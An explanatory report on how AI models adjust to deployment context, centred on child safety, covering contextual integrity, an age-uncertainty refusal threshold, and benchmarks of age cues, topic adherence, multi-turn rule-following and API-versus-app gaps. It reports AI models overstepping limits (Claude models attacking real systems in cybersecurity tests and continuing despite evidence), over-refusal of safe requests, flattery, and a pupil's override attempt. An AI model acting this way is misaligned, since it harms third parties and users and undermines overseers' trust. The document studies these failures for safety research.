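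To answer a question about drug doses, a model needs to know something about who is asking. A nurse on a ward may need to know the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and a vague answer could hurt her patient. If a distressed child asks the same question at home, the exact figure could be dangerous. A hospital that lets only its staff log in can state this in the system prompt, which is much better evidence than a stranger's claim to be a nurse. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which Claude may allow more latitude on maximum doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its limits.

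Even when a rule is fixed, some of the model's behaviour can still vary with context. The model can play a caller in despair for a charity's trainees, because that doesn't encourage anyone to do anything. The right helpline also depends on the country. OpenAI's sample reply to a suicidal user gives the American number and advises people elsewhere to check with their local health services, which is less convenient for a user in Ireland but still correct. Writing a reply that works in several settings is often easier than finding out which setting the model is in.

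Sometimes the message supplies enough context. Another of OpenAI's examples is a user who has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible danger, even though he hasn't mentioned suicide and it has no other information about him.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory in the 2000s, called *contextual integrity*, that helps to explain why the right behaviour differs between settings. It is a theory of privacy. On a common view, some information is private and the rest is public. Nissenbaum argues instead that privacy means the appropriate flow of information, and that each social setting has its own norms about which flows are appropriate. Five things describe a flow:

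- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes, for instance in confidence or by legal order

Changing any one of them can turn an appropriate flow into a violation. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant, the doctor may tell a midwife but not the patient's employer. The information is equally true and sensitive in both cases, but the recipient is different. The restriction serves the purpose of medicine, which is to make people healthy, because patients would hide their symptoms if doctors passed them on to employers. A new practice that breaks an established norm is therefore suspect, but it can be justified if it serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old practice did.

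OpenAI's October revision uses the term. KIberblick describes an example in which a user who once told the model she was pregnant asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, although the model could mention it in a private reply to her.

The theory deals with information about people, so it doesn't strictly cover whether to tell a child the maximum dose of a drug. But its reasoning applies fairly well to that question. Frank talk about doses is appropriate on a ward because it has trained staff, a shared purpose of treating patients and usually a pharmacist who checks the prescription, all of which a toy lacks.

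The paper *Position* (2025) argues that researchers apply the theory to language models inadequately, and calls its application "far from trivial". One difficulty is that a model could have all five facts about a flow and still not know the norm. Hospitals have had a long time to settle who may hear what, but nobody has settled whether a talking bear should repeat a child's secrets to her parents, and families would probably disagree.

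Contextual integrity also applies to the six kinds of fact in the table. A school may give the homework company a class list so that it can set suitable exercises. If the company passes a pupil's name and birth date to the model's developer, the information reaches a new recipient for a new purpose, which the school may not have agreed to. Passing on only an age range would give the model most of what it needs and intrude much less on the pupil's privacy.

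### How likely must it be that the user is a child?

Often the model, or the software around it, has only a probability that some fact about the context is true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for romantic role-play, and the chance that she is a minor is *p*. Treating an adult as a minor does harm *a*, and treating a minor as an adult does harm *m*.

If the chatbot refuses, it makes a mistake only if she is an adult, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*. If it agrees, it makes a mistake only if she is a minor, so the expected cost is *p* × *m*. Refusing is better when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is the same as:

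*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

If exposing a minor to unsuitable material is nineteen times as bad as frustrating an adult, the chatbot should refuse whenever the chance that the user is a minor is above 1/20, or 5 percent. It should therefore refuse some users who are very probably adults.

We can apply the threshold to the earlier age classifier example, where 10 percent of a million users were minors. Before the classifier estimates anyone's age, each user has a 10 percent chance of being a minor, so the chatbot should refuse everyone, which resembles New York's default. After the estimate, a flagged user has a 67 percent chance of being a minor and an unflagged user has a chance of about 1.2 percent. The chatbot should refuse flagged users and can agree with unflagged ones. Refusing unflagged users too would be worthwhile only if *m* were more than about 86 times *a*.

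One can also work backwards from a law to the costs it implies. Idaho's act, for example, gives no figure for its standard of "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, but suppose it means 95 percent. A threshold that high makes sense only if wrongly restricting an adult is nineteen times as bad as wrongly exposing a child, which few legislators would say they believe. (They may have had other reasons, such as sparing companies from liability for honest mistakes.)

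The harm done by misjudging a user's age depends on the behaviour, so the same age estimate can justify different responses to different requests. If swearing at a minor is only twice as bad as being needlessly prim with an adult, the threshold for clean language is a 33 percent chance that the user is a minor. The chatbot would then refuse romance to a user with a 10 percent chance of being a minor, but could still swear a little. For a reply to someone in crisis, *a* is close to zero because an adult also benefits from a careful answer. That puts the threshold close to zero too, so the chatbot should give everyone the same careful reply.

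Neither developer gives a number. Under OpenAI's under-18 principles, the model should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain, which implies that *m* is larger than *a*. Anthropic's warning against unfounded assumptions means that *p* must still reach some level before Claude changes its behaviour. For such cases, Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given setting, and ask which response would be best across all of them. If the setting is a talking toy, most of those people are children.

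The rule leaves out a good deal:

- Someone has to choose *a* and *m*. The adult's frustration and the child's injury fall on different people, and some would object to trading one against the other at all.
- It has only two kinds of user, although a 17-year-old and a 6-year-old need very different treatment.
- It has only two responses. The chatbot might ask a question, or find a reply that suits both ages, as with the tooth fairy.
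- It takes *p* as given. A better estimate may require a selfie or closer analysis of private conversations, which has a cost of its own.
- Users react to it. Once teenagers learn that mentioning homework makes the chatbot refuse, they will stop mentioning it.
- An error in *p* may repeat across millions of conversations, because they all use the same model.

Other safeguards also change the calculation. If a parental alert would prevent three-quarters of the harm to a minor, *m* falls from 19 to 4.75 times *a* and the threshold rises from 5 to about 17 percent. A chatbot that wrongly assumes the alert works will therefore take risks that it shouldn't.

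### The toy and the homework tool

The 14-year-old's message about harming herself reaches the same model from both products, but with quite different facts available.

| Fact | Talking toy | Homework tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and purpose | A toy maker selling a "best friend" | An education company helping with algebra |
| Access channel | Voice only | Typed text behind a school login |
| Likely user | A child in the age range on the box, which is wrong for her | A ninth-grade pupil, according to the class list |
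| Tools | None, or an app on a parent's phone | Possibly an alert to a counsellor |
| Law | Depends on where she lives, but the maker may know only where it shipped the toy | Probably the law of the school's state, unless an exemption applies |
| Other safeguards | A filter, if the maker added one | A filter, and staff during school hours |

OpenAI gives an example similar to the homework tool. The operator describes the user as a ninth-grade student and instructs the model to give hints instead of answers. When the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints. The operator included the school year for teaching purposes, but the model can also infer from it that the user is probably about 14.

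If this student wrote about harming herself, the root rule on self-harm would outrank the instruction to act as a maths tutor. Claude should reply similarly, because it has a duty to give safety information when a life is at risk. Both developers therefore intend their models to do more for her than Colorado's chatbot act may require of an algebra helper that is exempt.

The model still lacks information about what happens next. It shouldn't tell her that a counsellor will call unless a tool has confirmed that the alert went through, and even then nobody may read it until morning. Giving her a round-the-clock helpline is useful whether or not anyone sees the alert. The company also has to decide who receives the alert. Most schools' norms would allow it to go to a counsellor, but perhaps not to the teacher who marks her algebra.

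Suppose the toy maker sends the girl's words to the model with no system prompt. The model can still recognise a crisis from her words alone, but it has no information that a toy bear will read its answer aloud, so it may write three paragraphs and include a web link. The missing facts would matter much more if she had asked the toy to be her boyfriend, because that request doesn't indicate her age.

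The maker could supply most of the missing facts in a short paragraph. The paragraph could say that the model is the voice of a toy for children aged 5 to 9, that the speaker may be older or younger, that the toy has no screen, that no adult gets an alert, and that the toy is sold in Ireland. The age range would still be wrong for this girl, but the warning that a speaker may be older would give the model a reason to listen for signs of the speaker's age.

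A developer could also protect children when a toy maker doesn't tell the model that its users are children. If the developer kept a list of customers building for children, as PIRG's researcher suggested, it could attach a label to every conversation from those customers, much as OpenAI can do with its under-18 principles.

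## How well do current models adapt to their context?

A label or a careful system prompt protects a child only if the model acts on it. Researchers usually test this by keeping a request the same and changing what they tell the model about the setting. Nearly all the tested models give a child better answers when told the user's age. They do less well when they have to infer it from hints, and some seem to respond more to alarming words than to the age itself.

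### One question in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on contextual integrity. It pairs each of 450 questions that look harmful with two settings, one in which answering is safe and one in which it isn't. For instance, a question about how phishing emails work might come from a bank's security trainer or from someone with a stolen customer list. About 21 people judged each of the 900 resulting items (Stanford AIMS Lab, *CASE-Bench*).

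The setting strongly affected what people thought. If the setting made no difference, a result this strong would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 studies. The models often disagreed with people, especially commercial models in the safe settings, presumably because they still treated the questions as dangerous. A model like that would refuse to help the bank's trainer.

Those models are now out of date, but later work suggests that a model can react to context without reacting as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas in *Between Rules and Reality*, varying the consequences, emotions and relationships involved. Nearly all the models changed their judgments, becoming more willing to break a rule. But the changes that most affected the models differed from those that most affected people. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma didn't necessarily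 agree with them about how much a new fact should matter.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by giving them requests that sound harmless but are risky in their particular surroundings. One unsafe action counts as a failure, even if the agent then stops or finishes the job properly. Three people checked the automated grading of 300 runs by two recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and pairs of checkers agreed 93.3 percent of the time on average. The checkers could see the automated verdicts, which probably raised that figure. Still, people seem able to agree fairly well about what a setting requires once they know the permissions and the likely consequences.

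Most safety tests ignore the context in which a model is used. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, points out that these tests focus on dangers that apply to everyone, whereas the harm from advice about health or money depends on who receives it.

### Telling a model that the user is a child

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested six models under four system prompts, using 299 questions that a child might ask about subjects like sex, drugs and self-harm. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

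| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant for children | 4.3% | 5.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% |
| Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | 56.2% | 70.6% | 65.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, answering nothing irrelevant | 97.0% | 96.3% | 87.3% | 76.6% |
| The same, with a reminder to keep replies safe for a 12-year-old | 89.3% | 85.6% | 66.6% | 44.1% |

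Most models still answered nearly everything when children were only mentioned. Much of the later improvement may have come from confining the model to maths, which isn't the same as protecting a child. The final reminder reduced refusals in all six models, perhaps because it encouraged them to answer gently instead.

Khoo and colleagues counted a cold refusal and a referral to a professional as the same thing, so they couldn't tell which refusals were good. The difference matters most for questions about self-harm. In real school chat logs, they found a pupil asking, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" An AI maths tutor would have scored well for replying that this question was off topic.

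Those six models are no longer current, and later tests measure the quality of the answers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions suited to children aged 7 to 11. Each question had three versions. The first gave no sign of the user's age; the second included a hint, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing; and the third gave the child's age range in the system prompt. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

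With no sign of age, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Stating the age added 1.67 points on average and took every model above 3.8, while a hint added 0.89, about half as much. Without a hint, the models had no way to know that they should write for a seven-year-old, so their low scores aren't really errors of judgment. But those scores are a fair estimate of what happens when a toy maker forwards children's questions with no system prompt. With no sign of age, 83.8 percent of the answers about self-harm involved a refusal without adequate guidance.

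Even the standard advice to talk to a trusted adult can go wrong. Arif and colleagues examined 65 responses to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification.

A larger test by KORA, a project that measures child safety, also showed the benefit of stating an age. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that every model improved when the testers gave the child's age, by 26 points on average. But newer models weren't always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than two of its successors, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4.

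In November, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* that telling a model the user is a teenager doesn't reliably prevent unsuitable answers to ordinary requests. They told six models that the user was a teenager, then made 43 requests that plainly involved alcohol, drugs or sex and 75 ordinary requests for films or television series. Qwen3.5-27B handled all 43 acceptably but failed on 80 percent of the ordinary requests, often by recommending titles rated for adults. The failure rate was also higher on ordinary requests for GPT-5.4-mini, by 54 percentage points, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 48. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, at about 15 points.

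Misra and colleagues then changed one word in the ordinary requests, so that a "cozy" film marathon became an "explicit" one. Failures fell in five of the six models, by as much as 57 points, mostly because the models refused, though the change for Claude Haiku 4.5 was too small to rule out chance. With Gemini 3 Flash, failures rose by nearly 60 points. The researchers also copied a model's internal activity for the changed word from one run into another. This altered the answers only when they did it in the model's early layers, which earlier research links to the meanings of individual words. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to the word itself rather than to what a teenager should watch.

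The result is worrying for rules about relationships, even though an adult-rated film is not a serious harm to a 17-year-old and someone who asks for an explicit film does want something different. The 14-year-old's message about harming herself contains the kind of words that lead a model to respond cautiously, but a request to be her boyfriend contains none of them. Misra and colleagues didn't test such requests, so it's unclear whether the weakness extends to them.

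*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Some of its 500 prompts are written as if by a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot or using it as a therapist, and others as if by someone trying to exploit children. Failure rates for seven leading models ranged from 2 to 58 percent, so an operator's choice of model can matter a lot. The standard is somewhat subjective, though. When a second parent re-rated 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78 percent of the time.

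### Keeping to the operator's topic and rules

Several exemptions in chatbot laws depend on a bot staying on its subject. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. It gave 20 models with published weights the system prompts of 21 specialised assistants, with detailed lists of what each could and couldn't discuss. It then asked them 3,351 exam questions on other subjects, first plainly and then rewritten to look relevant. For instance, a clinic's scheduling assistant might receive a maths problem disguised as a question about appointments.

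| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral's model resisted the disguised questions best, but it refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Reminding a model of its system prompt when a question arrived helped considerably.

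Stronger models have replaced these 2025 models at the frontier, but a small toy maker or game studio may still use one because the weights are free. The off-topic questions were harmless, so a model that answers a disguised maths problem might still refuse to discuss self-harm. Still, a system prompt alone doesn't ensure that a bot "cannot" leave its subject, which is a problem for any company whose exemption requires this.

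Models follow rules less accurately in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models followed rules over as many as 50 turns. When the testers added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percent between the first turn and the last. Models had the most trouble when rules accumulated, and recovered when new rules replaced old ones. Operators should therefore get better results by giving all their rules at the start, as they normally do in a system prompt.

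Some of this deterioration occurs because longer conversations give a model more chances to break a rule. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of its replies, and a lapse in one reply doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one lapse in 50 replies is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. A law that treats every unlawful output as a violation is therefore much harder to obey in a companion app than in a tool that answers one question at a time.

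*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes newer models, some from September, and measures behaviour that New York bans for minors, such as flattery and speaking as if human. The testers gave each model real conversations and had it write the reply at every turn. Grok-4.7 did best of the 16 models, but still broke at least one rule in 39 percent of conversations, compared with 32 percent of single opening questions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place on opening questions to eleventh in full conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because of flattery and humanlike speech. An operator that chose its model based on short tests could easily choose the wrong one.

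A model may break a rule because it has lost track of the rule or because it gives in to the user. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) and *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) both distinguish these causes by examining whether a model follows the rules it can still recall. Repeating the system prompt might help a homework tool that has lost track of its instruction to give only hints, but not one that can still recall the instruction and gives in when a pupil pleads.

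How an operator writes its policy may also matter. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests how support agents with a written policy handle simulated customers who argue or react badly to a refusal. In a pilot with one model, the customers' behaviour changed the outcome only where the policy gave them a way to get what they wanted. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that operators should be careful about writing exceptions into rules meant to protect children.

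### The same model through an API and an app

Most of these researchers used APIs, which are cheaper and easier to automate than apps. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether API results carry over to chatbot interfaces. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the developer's own chat website. They switched off memory, opened a new chat for every prompt and repeated each prompt five times.

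All seven systems averaged lower scores across nine benchmarks through the website than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points overall. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse through the website on a benchmark for flattery, which pairs people's accounts of a personal dispute with versions that reverse who was in the wrong. A model is flattering its user if it sides with the writer both times.

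The websites' hidden system prompts don't seem to explain much of the gap between apps and APIs. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of those prompts to their API requests for five of the systems, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the other available settings didn't close it either. The companies don't confirm that an app and an API run exactly the same version of a model, so some of the difference may lie in the weights. Whatever the cause, someone who tests only the API can't be sure how the app behaves.

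*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested two older models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played a user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, and two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API.

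Testers can't simply apply a correction to API results, because the direction of the difference changed between two models from the same company. The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5's API produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October it produced much more helpful behaviour than harmful, under the same model name. With only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, the exact ratios are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

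Factual answers can also differ between a model's API and its app. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that Gemini displayed 661 different websites as sources through its API and 376 through its app.

### The tests that reached the real internet

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked these systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and largely withdrew that explanation.

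All four cases came from exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic examined three of the cases in depth.

| Model | What it concluded about its setting | What it did with evidence to the contrary |
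|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | Noted several times that its next step would work either way, and continued |
| An internal research model | It had reached a replica of the entire internet | Misread the results of its own checks, but eventually saw its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Almost never questioned whether it had permission |

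Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers tested whether the model had simply been mistaken by restarting it from points in the middle of the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistake had been the whole cause, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner.

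The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have meant giving up its task. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, and uses *recklessness* for the willingness to continue despite possible harm.

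The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better information about its permissions would probably have helped. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning didn't increase during reinforcement learning, and more training aimed at alignment reduced it. The company's evidence about what the models believed is also limited, because a model's written reasoning may leave things out and measurements of its internal activity gave only weak support. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently.

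Not every such incident came from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Stating the limits in advance may not prevent violations either. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents attempted each task without limits and then with them, and models of very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the limits. The benchmark's tasks can be completed only by breaking the limits, so violations should be rarer where an agent has a permitted way to succeed.

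An operator who tells a model that nothing in its setting is real can give it a reason to continue with something it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's default is for a model to assume that its actions have real side effects unless it is explicitly told otherwise. That default wouldn't have prevented what Claude did, because Claude's instructions stated that nothing was real.

### What tests of a bare model can miss

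Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't predicted the incidents. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is therefore unclear whether they would also attack real systems or acted this way only because they recognised a test.

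Child-safety tests have the same problem, because another AI usually plays the child. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded positively. A more suspicious model might have decided that nobody was in danger, and its replies would then have been poor evidence of how it treats a real person in distress. The test could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

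Automated graders are a further weakness. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as graders and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful replies from one model ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, depending on which version of the instructions the grader received. I therefore trust a comparison within one test, such as the same model with and without a stated age, much more than small differences between scores from different tests.

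Testers can avoid some of these problems by using the finished product. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps through their ordinary interfaces, with default settings, using an AI that played a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17. Of the 1,144 conversations, 47 percent failed. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, and apps built for schools did better than companions and general assistants. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. A test that checked only whether the model offered a helpline would have passed that reply.

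The results for individual apps are less precise than the total. KORA ran four conversations per app for each of 26 risks. An app that mishandled one conversation in five about a particular risk would still pass all four about 41 percent of the time.

Evidence is scarcest for AI features embedded in other products. Common Sense Media's *My AI* describes the assistant inside Snapchat, which runs on OpenAI's technology with customised safeguards. Every user gets it automatically, and only paying subscribers can remove it. KORA found that the assistant taught a 14-year-old precise fighting techniques, but outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay with OpenAI's model, Snapchat's instructions or a missing filter. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) covers another embedded product, but it scores dialogue quality, not how the assistant treats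 a vulnerable passenger.

The gap matters because three-quarters of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results, according to Common Sense Media. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that parents and schools can't turn off Google's AI answers.

None of these studies tested one known version of a model by sending it the same messages through the developer's app, a messaging app, a homework tool and a toy. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the girl's protection comes from the model's weights and how much from each operator. The comparison would require operators to disclose which model they use, and testers to repeat the work whenever that model changed. It would also still rely on a simulated girl. Only the AI companies can currently see records of how children really use their products, and Herlin has asked them to share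 those records in anonymised form.
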